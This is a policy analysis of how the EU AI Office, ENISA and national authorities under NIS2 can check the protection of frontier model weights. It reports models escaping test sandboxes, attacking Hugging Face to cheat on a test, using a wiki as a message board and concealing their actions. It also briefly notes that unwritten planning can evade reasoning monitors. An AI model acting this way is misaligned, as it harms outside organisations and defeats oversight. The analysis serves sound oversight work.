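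Under the procedural rules, the Commission must assess how a person or organisation protects information before appointing them as an expert, and the expert must maintain appropriate security throughout the appointment. Providers normally send documents digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. The signature shows who sent a document and whether anybody has changed it, but it doesn't hide the contents, so the Commission also needs a secure channel.

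Some people outside the Commission may see confidential material. *Article 78 Confidentiality* lets the Commission share it with regulators in other countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. A provider facing a fine can also ask to see the Commission's file, which might contain a cloud company's description of its defences. The Commission then gives the full documents only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who must not pass them on to the provider. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document even from them.

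The AI Office can reduce these risks by collecting less. Evaluators could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's own computers, or watch an engineer demonstrate a security measure, without taking copies. But the AI Office would then have less evidence if the Commission later wanted to impose a fine.

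## What has the AI Office done with its powers so far?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office appears to have used only one of them, the power to request information. In August 2026 it asked developers how they prevent the theft of their models. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By early December, the European Commission had not announced a model evaluation, a demand for better security or a fine.

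### A year of dialogue

Until August 2026 the AI Office could not force developers to answer questions, so it relied on technical compliance dialogues. According to the European Commission, the office received information from providers and used the talks to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler describes the office's approach in that period as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this is a first-hand account from the companies' side.

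Talks of this kind have advantages for cybersecurity. An engineer can explain in an hour how a company controls access to its weights. Officials can point out a gap, and the company can close it without first admitting that it broke the law. But officials depend on what the company chooses to tell them. The fine for misleading information most naturally applies to answers to formal requests, so a company risks less by leaving something out of a conversation than out of a formal answer.

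The Commission planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel as a safeguard for this first year, and expected the AI Office to be able to act on them from August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But the Commission did not announce the appointment of the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, so there was nobody to send alerts for ten of the twelve months (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

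Outsiders cannot tell whether the dialogues led any company to protect its weights better, because the Commission does not appear to have published what it asked or learned. It has good reason to keep details that would help a thief secret, but it could still publish how many companies it spoke to about security, or which weaknesses were common, without naming anyone.

The dialogues did not end when enforcement began. The Commission said beforehand that the AI Office would continue them and "if anything, intensify" them.

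### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that they had gone out that week.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the EU wanted to make sure developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for the infrastructure behind their models. She said the main question was how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. Recital 115 leaves it unclear whether the Act covers self-exfiltration, but Virkkunen's mention of AI suggests that the Commission thinks it does, or at least that it may ask developers about it.

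The requests also covered how much access developers give to outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The letters do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the AI Office asked for evidence, such as access logs and break-in test results, or only for descriptions of security measures.

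Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can leave a request of this name unanswered without being fined, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Euractiv similarly reports that under the AI Act, the Commission sends a second request to a company that does not reply, and can fine it if it still does not answer. If Euractiv is right, a company could delay by ignoring the first letter without being fined for it.

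### Which developers had to answer?

In August, Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. In October, she said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). This is the clearest sign so far that the AI Office is applying the rules to developers in China, none of which has signed the Code of Practice.

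Virkkunen told Euractiv that the AI Office left some developers out of its requests because it had already been in very close dialogue with them in the preceding months. Cornelißen (2026) similarly reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office.

This is a sensible way to use a small staff, since the office doesn't have to ask for what it already knows. But the developers in closest contact with the office are probably those with the most capable models, whose weights are most worth stealing. Some of them may have explained their security only in informal talks, where a misleading answer carries less legal risk than in a reply to a formal request. A short formal request to confirm those answers in writing would have removed this difference in risk.

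It is not clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies left out. In mid-September the Commission would say only that it was in close contact with both. By October both had received formal requests, but according to published accounts, those requests were about models that escaped from tests. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure that either company has formally answered the August question about theft.

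The number of companies that had to answer it is also unknown. Euractiv reported that the AI Office had separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the same figure for all the requests, which went to companies in the US, Europe and Asia. According to Mätzler, only providers of models with systemic risk received the additional questions on Article 55, so the AI Office probably questioned well under 30 companies about security.

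### Models that broke out of their tests

The August requests followed several incidents in which AI models attacked outside organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The test environment was connected to the internet because somebody had configured it wrongly, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026).

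The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, examined the OpenAI case. The immediate lesson, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead models to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. A model that understands the safeguards and plans around them is much harder to contain than a careless configuration is to correct, and the panel doubts that today's safeguards will work against such models.

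These were failures to contain a model, not thefts of weights. A model can attack another organisation by sending commands over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Those commands might total only a few megabytes, so a limit on outgoing data could stop a model from copying itself but not from attacking others.

A breakout still matters for the security of the weights, because the model has got past one of the barriers that should also keep it from sending them out. To judge how close the model came to doing so, the AI Office would have to find out what else the model could reach from the test environment and whether any account the model controlled could read the stored weights.

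The two kinds of failure engage the provider's duties differently:

| Duty | Somebody steals the weights | A model attacks outsiders during a test |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | Relevant, because a thief could misuse the model | The most relevant duty, because loss of control and cyberattacks are systemic risks |
| Ensure adequate cybersecurity (Article 55) | The most relevant duty | Open to dispute, unless the breakout also exposed the weights |
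| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Unclear until the theft causes harm | Applies if the attack caused serious harm, for instance to property |
| Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice | Nearly all measures | Mainly the promise to run models in sandboxes |

The dispute over cybersecurity in the right-hand column arises because Article 55 requires protection "for" the model and its infrastructure. That wording suggests the duty covers threats to the model, but not threats the model poses to others. But the EU's general definition of cybersecurity includes protecting other people affected by cyber threats. The Commission may not need to settle this, since it can rely on the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

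### Incident reports and the September warning

OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face break-in, Euractiv reported. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its powers, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

More cases became public in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, according to Cornelißen. On 11 September, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

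Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report on the wiki had arrived. According to The Next Web, which Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known about the case for weeks before confirming it. The date matters because the Act and the Code both require prompt reports of serious incidents, although it is debatable whether misuse of a wiki counts as one. If a model's weights were stolen, a reporting delay of several weeks would give the thief time to sell the model before the AI Office knew about the theft.

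Regnier also said that an incident report is "not just a tick-box" and has to be precise about the measures a company intends to take. This standard is useful for cybersecurity because a company that reported a theft would have to explain how it would protect the remaining copies, and the AI Office could later compare that explanation with what the company did.

Regnier gave the Commission's sharpest public warning the same day, 11 September, saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

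A recall would not suit these incidents well, because the models attacked outsiders while their developers were testing them, and a developer can keep testing a model that it no longer sells in Europe.

### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control. According to the European Commission, the members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, and whether people can still monitor what models do.

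The panel then contributed questions to formal requests for information sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say in which cases their models had breached containment, whether any of those cases affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices.

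The Commission asked about every such case, including any that had not been in the news. The public had learned of the RubyGems attack, for example, from outside researchers four months after it happened. A company that omits a case from a formal answer risks a fine if the case is discovered later, which gives the AI Office a way to learn of incidents it could not detect itself.

The question about changed security practices is the one most closely related to protecting weights. If a company replied that it had separated its test machines from the storage that holds its weights, the AI Office would learn that they had previously shared a network. But a company could instead describe only better monitoring of tests.

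Both companies had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. This is the only public evidence of how well informal cooperation works when something has gone wrong, and it is not encouraging. The Commission had said it was in close contact with both companies, yet it still needed its formal powers to get the information it wanted.

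In November the Commission wanted more information from the two companies, including about claims that the newest models are technically harder to monitor, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The report may describe a second round of questions or further details of the October requests. Monitoring is also a defence against theft by a model. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of a forbidden plan, so a model that planned without writing anything down could prepare to copy its weights unnoticed.

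### Replies and possible proceedings

Both companies have replied. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The replies are not public, and no result of the August requests appears to be public either.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it might open that month or in January. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, and the Commission has not confirmed the plan. The Commission can open an investigation without concluding that a company broke the law, and it could close the case without a fine.

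A case would probably depend first on whether the Act applies to models being tested. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised that question in October, and lawyers have argued that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the Commission argues the case in that way, the case will concern the duty to assess and mitigate risks, so the first decision under Article 55 might leave open what an "adequate" level of cybersecurity is. But a decision that the risk duties apply to models being tested would make it harder for a company to argue that it need not protect those models' weights.

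### Does the AI Office have enough security specialists?

The AI Office has a small staff to assess these replies. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, while Stan reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36. The figures may cover different teams, or one may exclude people who had not yet started.

Neither figure shows how many of these people could judge a developer's security. Agence Europe reported Virkkunen as saying that the majority had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". If she meant the safety unit, at least 21 people there have a technical background. The number who specialise in cybersecurity is not public.

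"Cybersecurity" also covers different skills. Some specialists test whether a model can find flaws in software or plan an attack, and the AI Office needs them to assess the risk that criminals will use models for hacking. Judging whether a model's weights are safe would take people who know how to secure a data centre, manage encryption keys or spot unusual copying in an access log. An office could have a dozen people who test models and nobody who can make that judgement.

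The AI Office has found more experts, but mostly to study models. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, such as evaluating whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A contractor hired for this work might not know how to inspect a company's servers.

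The Scientific Panel is the most flexible source of help. Some of its members have experience in engineering and technical auditing, and the panel has already shown with the October requests that it can improve the AI Office's questions. In November, members discussed their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Weight protection was not listed separately, but it could fall under cyber risk or loss of control. Most members also have other jobs, largely in universities, so they could not replace permanent staff in a long investigation.

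Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and channels for complaints. Reports from people inside the companies can partly make up for the office's lack of staff. An engineer who knows that hundreds of colleagues can copy a model's weights without approval could report in ten minutes what officials might take months to discover from documents.

Several organisations want the EU to do more of the checking itself. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, so the EU needs the capacity to verify them. Members of the European Parliament and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also signed it. Pour Demain has also called for at least 160 staff by 2030, about four times as many as the AI safety unit has now.

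After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical means to enforce its rules. In the Commission's published reply of June 2026, Virkkunen gave staff numbers, mentioned support from ENISA, and said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. The Commission has also said that it had the necessary structures and skills in place before then.

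These answers are about the office's general readiness and do not show whether it could check the security of several developers at once. Reading a company's written answers, which is all the AI Office has publicly done so far, takes far fewer people than searching its logs and testing its access controls. More staff would help only if they had the right skills. The open letter gives computing power and evaluation results as examples of claims to verify, and someone who can check those may have no experience of protecting files from an intelligence agency.

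## What part does ENISA play?

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could provide some of the skills the AI Office may lack, but it has no power of its own to inspect or fine an AI developer. In 2026 it began testing frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such tests can show how well a model finds software flaws, but almost nothing about whether a thief could copy the model's weights.

### An adviser without powers over companies

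The EU set up ENISA in 2004, and the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 made it permanent. The agency advises EU institutions on policy, publishes guidance and an annual report on threats, and organises exercises in which authorities and companies respond to a large simulated attack. It also works on certification (ENISA, 2026), drafting schemes under which independent assessors check the security of products and services.

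According to the European Commission's web page *Cybersecurity Act*, ENISA helps member states handle incidents if they request it. It also runs the secretariat of the network that links national incident response teams. If somebody stole a model's weights from a data centre in Finland, the Finnish authorities could ask ENISA to help work out how the thief got in, but the developer would not have to give ENISA's staff access to anything.

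The 2019 Act does not allow ENISA to enter a company's premises, demand documents or impose penalties. It leaves enforcement to other authorities, most of them national, and the AI Act did not change this.

ENISA is also small for an agency that covers the whole European economy. In the mid-2020s it had somewhat more than 100 staff and a budget of roughly €25 million a year. RAND assumes that a leading state-sponsored hacking group assigns about as many people to a single operation.

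### ENISA's place in the AI Act

The AI Act gives ENISA two advisory roles. Article 67 makes it a permanent member of the advisory forum, where companies, academics, civil society groups and public bodies give technical advice to the Commission and the AI Board. The other permanent members are the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and three European standards organisations. Under Recital 78, the Commission should also cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI systems.

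Neither provision is specifically about general-purpose models. The recital refers only to AI systems, in a passage about products that must also comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and hardware. The forum can advise on any part of the AI Act, so ENISA could use its seat to suggest what "adequate" protection of model weights should include. Its best opportunity would probably be when the Commission plans to request a harmonised standard, because the Commission has to consult the forum first. But ENISA is one of many members, and the Commission doesn't have to follow the forum's advice.

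The Commission can also consult ENISA directly. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen said the agency supports DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and the department's own cybersecurity unit. It is unclear whether ENISA has helped to examine a developer's defences, but it could do so without new powers. For example, an ENISA specialist reading a Model Report might notice that a company encrypts its weights but lets too many administrators use the keys, and could then draft a question about this for the AI Office's next request for information.

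ENISA might hear of some break-ins before the AI Office does. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, companies that sell software must report severe incidents affecting the security of their products through a platform that ENISA runs. An attack that began with a flaw in a developer's desktop application could fall under this rule. If a thief copied model weights from an internal server without affecting any product on sale, the developer would probably not have to report the theft under this rule.

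### How ENISA got access to Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and described it as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave a preview to about 200 organisations, including the US government (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). European policymakers and cybersecurity officials also wanted access, and by early June Anthropic had offered ENISA access.

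Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards before ENISA could use the model, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency did not yet have active access. Later in June, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the preview. Constantin describes ENISA as cut off, though it probably lost only the prospect of access.

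On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. He added that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) noted that selected partners had by then been using Mythos 5 for three months. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that a newer version, 5.1, was still closed. ENISA does not appear to have published any results.

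ENISA negotiated this access. The AI Office can demand access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92, but ENISA has no such power, and the June order showed that a foreign government can also block access. An agency that depends on a company's goodwill to test its models may find it awkward to criticise that company's security. This could be a problem if the Commission wanted ENISA to evaluate a developer on its behalf, because the Commission has to consider whether outside experts are independent of the provider.

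### Why these tests leave the weights unchecked

A tester needs only an account to measure how well a model finds security flaws. The tester might send the model the code of a web server with ten known flaws and count how many it finds. If it finds nine, the tester has learned that the model would be a powerful tool for a hacker. But the model runs on computers that its developer controls, and the tester receives only its answers, so the tester still doesn't know whether the weights are encrypted, how many employees can copy them or whether anyone would notice if they did.

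The results are somewhat relevant to the duty to protect the weights, because protection should increase with the harm a stolen model could do. ENISA's findings could help the AI Office decide how strong a developer's defences should be, but somebody else would have to check whether the developer has those defences.

Under the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* of July 2026, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, were to create a secure testing platform by the end of that year. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure would be able to use it to test AI tools on simulated networks, for instance to see how well a model finds and repairs flaws in power grid software. Participants would arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs, while ENISA would select the participants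 and combine their results.

The European Commission plans a separate EU evaluation capacity in 2027 for checking compliance with the AI Act. It says the platform is not meant for this work, which takes "different skills and resources". The new body would support the AI Office by assessing what models can do and how well developers' measures against systemic risks work. Those measures could include protecting model weights, but the plan is mostly about models' abilities and their misuse.

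| | Testing AI for cyber defence | Evaluating a model's systemic risks | Checking the protection of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Can the model find and repair flaws in a hospital's software? | Could the model help a criminal attack the hospital, and do its safeguards prevent this? | Could a criminal copy the model? |
| What the tester needs | An account | An account, and often deeper access to the model | Access to servers, logs and security staff |
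| Who does it or may do it | ENISA, and users of the planned platform | The AI Office, outside evaluators and the planned EU evaluation capacity | The AI Office, under its powers over providers |

ENISA is also helping the Commission write a "blueprint", due by the end of 2026, on how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The blueprint should include a plan in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access, as happened in June. It will contain security criteria meant to ensure that giving an organisation access does not create undue risk, but they are not a test of how the developer stores the weights.

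None of this creates new duties for developers. The news site The Record noted that the action plan has no legal force because the Commission chose not to propose new legislation with it. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described it as mostly recommendations.

### The plan to replace the Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation, known as the Cybersecurity Act 2, that would replace the 2019 Act and give ENISA more to do. According to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*, ENISA would issue early alerts about cyber threats and support responses to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. An early alert might warn an AI developer about a flaw in software that its engineers use to log in from home. But neither task would let ENISA check whether the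 developer had fixed the flaw.

The proposal would also let the EU identify equipment suppliers and countries that pose serious cybersecurity risks, and then require measures against them, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act Review package*. These measures could affect the equipment in some European data centres where AI models run, but they would not involve inspecting how a developer guards its weights.

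The proposal was still under negotiation in late 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (May 2026) records general support among member states for a stronger ENISA, along with requests to clarify its new operational role. Several governments questioned the cost of sending two national experts each to the agency. The 27 member states would together send 54 people, about half as many as ENISA employed in the mid-2020s. Several governments also asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal has the right legal basis.

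Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* that a provisional timetable put the European Parliament's committee vote in January 2027 and its full vote in March. Industry opposition continued in November, when Deutsche Telekom urged the German government to resist the plan. In *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*, Seyfferth (2026) linked the dispute to the cost of replacing equipment from China's Huawei. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a common text, so the law is unlikely to take effect before the spring of 2027.

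### Could a developer get an EU certificate for protecting its weights?

Certification is the part of ENISA's work closest to checking a company's security, but the agency does not carry out the checks. The Commission requests a scheme, ENISA drafts it and the Commission adopts it. Accredited laboratories or national authorities then assess products and issue certificates. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it.

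The 2019 Act has three levels of assurance, and the upper two are defined partly by the kind of attacker they cover. A certificate at the "substantial" level covers attackers with limited skills and resources. The "high" level covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, and assessors have to test the product by trying to break in. These two levels resemble a Security Goal under the Code of Practice, except that an outsider checks whether the product meets them.

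No existing scheme covers the protection of model weights. Certificates under the 2019 Act are for products, services and processes, not for a company's defences as a whole. The first scheme, which the Commission adopted in 2024, covers products such as smart cards and security chips. A developer could strengthen one of the measures it has promised under the Code by storing its encryption keys on a certified chip. But a thief with a trusted engineer's password may be able to read the weights without attacking the chip.

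A scheme for cloud services would be more useful, because many developers keep weights on rented servers. ENISA published a draft in 2020, but governments disagreed for years over whether to exclude cloud companies subject to foreign law. The scheme was still not in force when the Commission proposed the new Cybersecurity Act.

The proposed law would make a suitable certificate easier to create because it would let assessors certify an organisation's overall security, or "cyber posture". A scheme for AI developers could then require a register of every copy of the weights, limits on outgoing data and background checks on staff. The Commission would first have to request such a scheme, and it does not appear to have done so. ENISA would normally have one year to draft it, according to the National Law Review. If the law took effect in mid-2027 and the Commission made its request immediately,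 the draft would be ready in mid-2028 and the first certificates would come later.

A certificate would also have less legal effect for a model than for a high-risk AI system. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a recognised EU cybersecurity certificate is presumed to meet the requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. The Act has no equivalent rule for Article 55. A provider outside the Code could offer a certificate as part of its "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission would decide how much it proved, depending on what the assessors had examined. For example, if they had examined only the servers that run the model for customers, the certificate would not cover the research computers on which the company was training its next model.

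## Can national cybersecurity authorities inspect a frontier developer?

National cybersecurity authorities, such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI, cannot inspect a developer under the AI Act, because the Act leaves general-purpose models to the European Commission. Under NIS2, however, they can enter the data centres of large cloud companies, which the AI Office cannot do, and some of these data centres hold copies of frontier models. Inspectors can check the building and the cloud company's security, but usually not how the developer controls access to its own model. They also can't inspect weights held in the United States.

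### What the AI Act leaves to national authorities

*Article 88* (activeMind.legal) gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. The aim, according to *Recital 162* (European Commission), is to make the best use of expertise and synergies at EU level. A frontier model is the same product in all 27 member states. If each state supervised it separately, their authorities would compete for the same few specialists and might reach different conclusions about the same servers.

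The Act gives most national tasks to market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on sale in their country. A member state can choose its cybersecurity agency for this job, but Germany gave it mainly to its telecoms and energy regulator, the Federal Network Agency. A cybersecurity agency such as Germany's BSI may therefore have to go through another authority to use even the limited rights the Act grants.

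Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, but does not specify when national authorities should be told. A report to the Finnish authorities would clearly make sense if somebody copied a model's weights from a data centre in Finland, but if the theft happened in Texas, the provider could argue that no member state needed to know. The rule is clearer for high-risk AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the law, the AI Office must promptly pass relevant incident information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its representative is based.

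National authorities can also ask the AI Office for information about a model, but only to complete an investigation of a high-risk AI system. Suppose a French authority is investigating software that helps control an electricity grid, and the developer of the underlying model refuses to explain how it prevents tampering. Once the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get an answer, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply the information the Office considers relevant. The authority could not use this right just to find out whether a thief could copy the model's weights. National authorities will also have little reason to use the right before December 2027, when the first rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

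Under Article 88(2), a market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks under the Act. The Commission can refuse and has no deadline for replying. By contrast, for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus gives the office four months to tell the authority whether it will act.

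Governments and the European Parliament argued about who should supervise those systems. A negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026) listed the question among five political issues for a meeting on 28 April. The final law gives most of this work to the AI Office, but national authorities must assist it and may carry out inspections on its behalf. The office may also appoint national investigative teams as experts. These provisions don't cover models, so the AI Office cannot use them to send BSI to check how a developer guards its weights.

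### What NIS2 lets national authorities inspect

NIS2 requires companies in important sectors to manage the risks to their networks and computer systems. These sectors include cloud computing and data centre services, but the directive does not list AI development as a separate sector.

The strictest supervision applies to "essential" entities, which include cloud and data centre companies with at least 250 employees, or a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. The large cloud companies easily qualify. Springlex's *Article 32 Supervisory and enforcement measures in relation to essential entities* lists the minimum powers national authorities must have over them: on-site inspections, random checks, regular security audits, and extra audits after a significant incident. Authorities can also demand documents, give binding instructions and impose fines. The maximum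 fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Smaller companies in these sectors are usually "important" entities. According to ENISA's *Supervision of entities in scope*, authorities supervise them only after the fact, for instance when there is evidence of an infringement. The details depend on national law.

NIS2 also gives a company 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and generally a month after that to send a final report. If a thief stole weights by breaking into a cloud company's systems, a national authority might know within a day, while a signatory of the Code of Practice has five days to tell the AI Office.

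Which authority may inspect which company depends on where the weights are and who runs the servers:

| Where the weights are | Authority with jurisdiction under NIS2 | Company it supervises | Are the weights within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers in an EU data centre | That of the member state where the cloud company has its main EU establishment | The cloud company | Partly: the building and servers, but not the developer's accounts and keys |
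| The developer's own data centre in the EU | Usually that of the developer's main EU establishment, if NIS2 covers the developer | The developer | Yes if NIS2 covers the developer, otherwise no |
| Servers in the United States | At most, that of the developer's main EU establishment or representative | The developer, through documents | No |

### A developer that rents servers in the EU

Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, which reproduces the NIS2 rules on jurisdiction, says a cloud company answers to the member state where it has its main establishment, meaning where it mostly takes its decisions about cybersecurity risks. If it takes them outside the EU, it answers to the member state where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, if that is unclear, where it has the most employees. For example, a Californian developer might rent servers near Frankfurt from a US cloud company that takes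 these decisions in Seattle but runs its European security team from Dublin. The cloud company would answer to Ireland, and BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority, would not automatically supervise the data centre.

DLA Piper (2025) says companies benefit from dealing with one authority instead of several. However, inspections are harder when the responsible authority is in a different country from the servers. Ireland could ask Germany for assistance, and BSI could then inspect the Frankfurt site.

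The inspectors could test whether a stranger can get into the server hall, look for devices an intruder has attached, and check how many of the cloud company's administrators can access customers' machines. The AI Office probably has no right to make such a visit itself.

The inspectors would learn much less about the developer. Under a typical cloud contract, the cloud company secures the building, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while each customer decides who can log in to its account. Even if a thief could download the weights with one password stolen from the developer's San Francisco office, the cloud company might still have met all its duties, and BSI would have no power to make the developer fix the problem.

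### A developer with its own data centre

A developer that owns its data centre may fall outside NIS2. Under recital 35 of the directive, the term "data centre service" excludes in-house data centres that a company runs for its own purposes. If a developer built a site in Sweden only to train its own models, the Swedish authority might have less power there than in a rented server hall.

The developer would come under NIS2 if it also sold computing power. Mistral announced such a service, Mistral Compute, in 2025. A large company running such a service from Paris would answer to ANSSI as a cloud provider.

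A developer that sells access to its model might also count as a cloud provider under NIS2. The directive defines a cloud service as one that offers on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a scalable pool of shared computing resources. Recital 33 counts software and applications among these resources, and customers who use a model through a programming interface share servers whose capacity can grow with demand. The developer could reply that its customers buy the model's outputs and don't administer any computing resources. No public decision appears to settle this question, which determines whether NIS2 covers most commercial frontier developers.

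If it does, national authorities have better access than the AI Office, because they can inspect the company that controls the building, the user accounts and the encryption keys. NIS2 covers the systems a company uses for its own operations as well as those it uses to provide services, so the inspection could include the servers on which it trains new models. ANSSI could check the developer's list of model copies against the machines in the data centre and ask an engineer to show who can read the copies.

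A developer might instead count as a research organisation, which NIS2 defines as an entity whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. It would then normally be an important entity, so an authority could inspect it only after receiving some indication that it was not complying.

### Weights that stay in the United States

The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority, cannot send inspectors to a data centre in Texas without US consent. International law requires a state to get another state's consent before carrying out official inspections on that state's territory, however EU law classifies the company.

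If the developer counts as a cloud provider and serves customers in the EU, a national authority can still demand its security policies, audit results and other evidence, and fine it for refusing. A developer without an EU office would have to appoint a representative, and the state where the representative is located would have jurisdiction. But the AI Office can already get much the same evidence through a request for information, and may also ask for remote access to the servers.

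A US developer may keep extra copies of its weights in Europe, to answer European customers faster or to process their data inside the EU. National authorities can inspect the cloud companies that host those copies. However, a thief needs only one copy, and guarding the European ones doesn't stop somebody from taking another from a research server in California. The most valuable weights, those of a new model that is not yet on sale, are the least likely to be in Europe, because no European customer is using them.

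### What BSI and ANSSI have done

In 2025 the two agencies mainly published advice. In February, ANSSI and partner agencies abroad issued a paper on the cyber risks of AI systems. In August, BSI and ANSSI published design principles for systems built on language models, based on the "zero trust" approach. Both documents are mostly for organisations that build or use AI systems, and neither sets out how a frontier developer should guard its weights.

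Anthropic's Mythos model made the subject more urgent in the spring of 2026. Of eight European cybersecurity authorities surveyed, only BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise's *Anthropic*, which cited Politico. BSI held discussions with the company but had no direct access to the model. The industry association Bitkom warned in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that the German government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier models can do.

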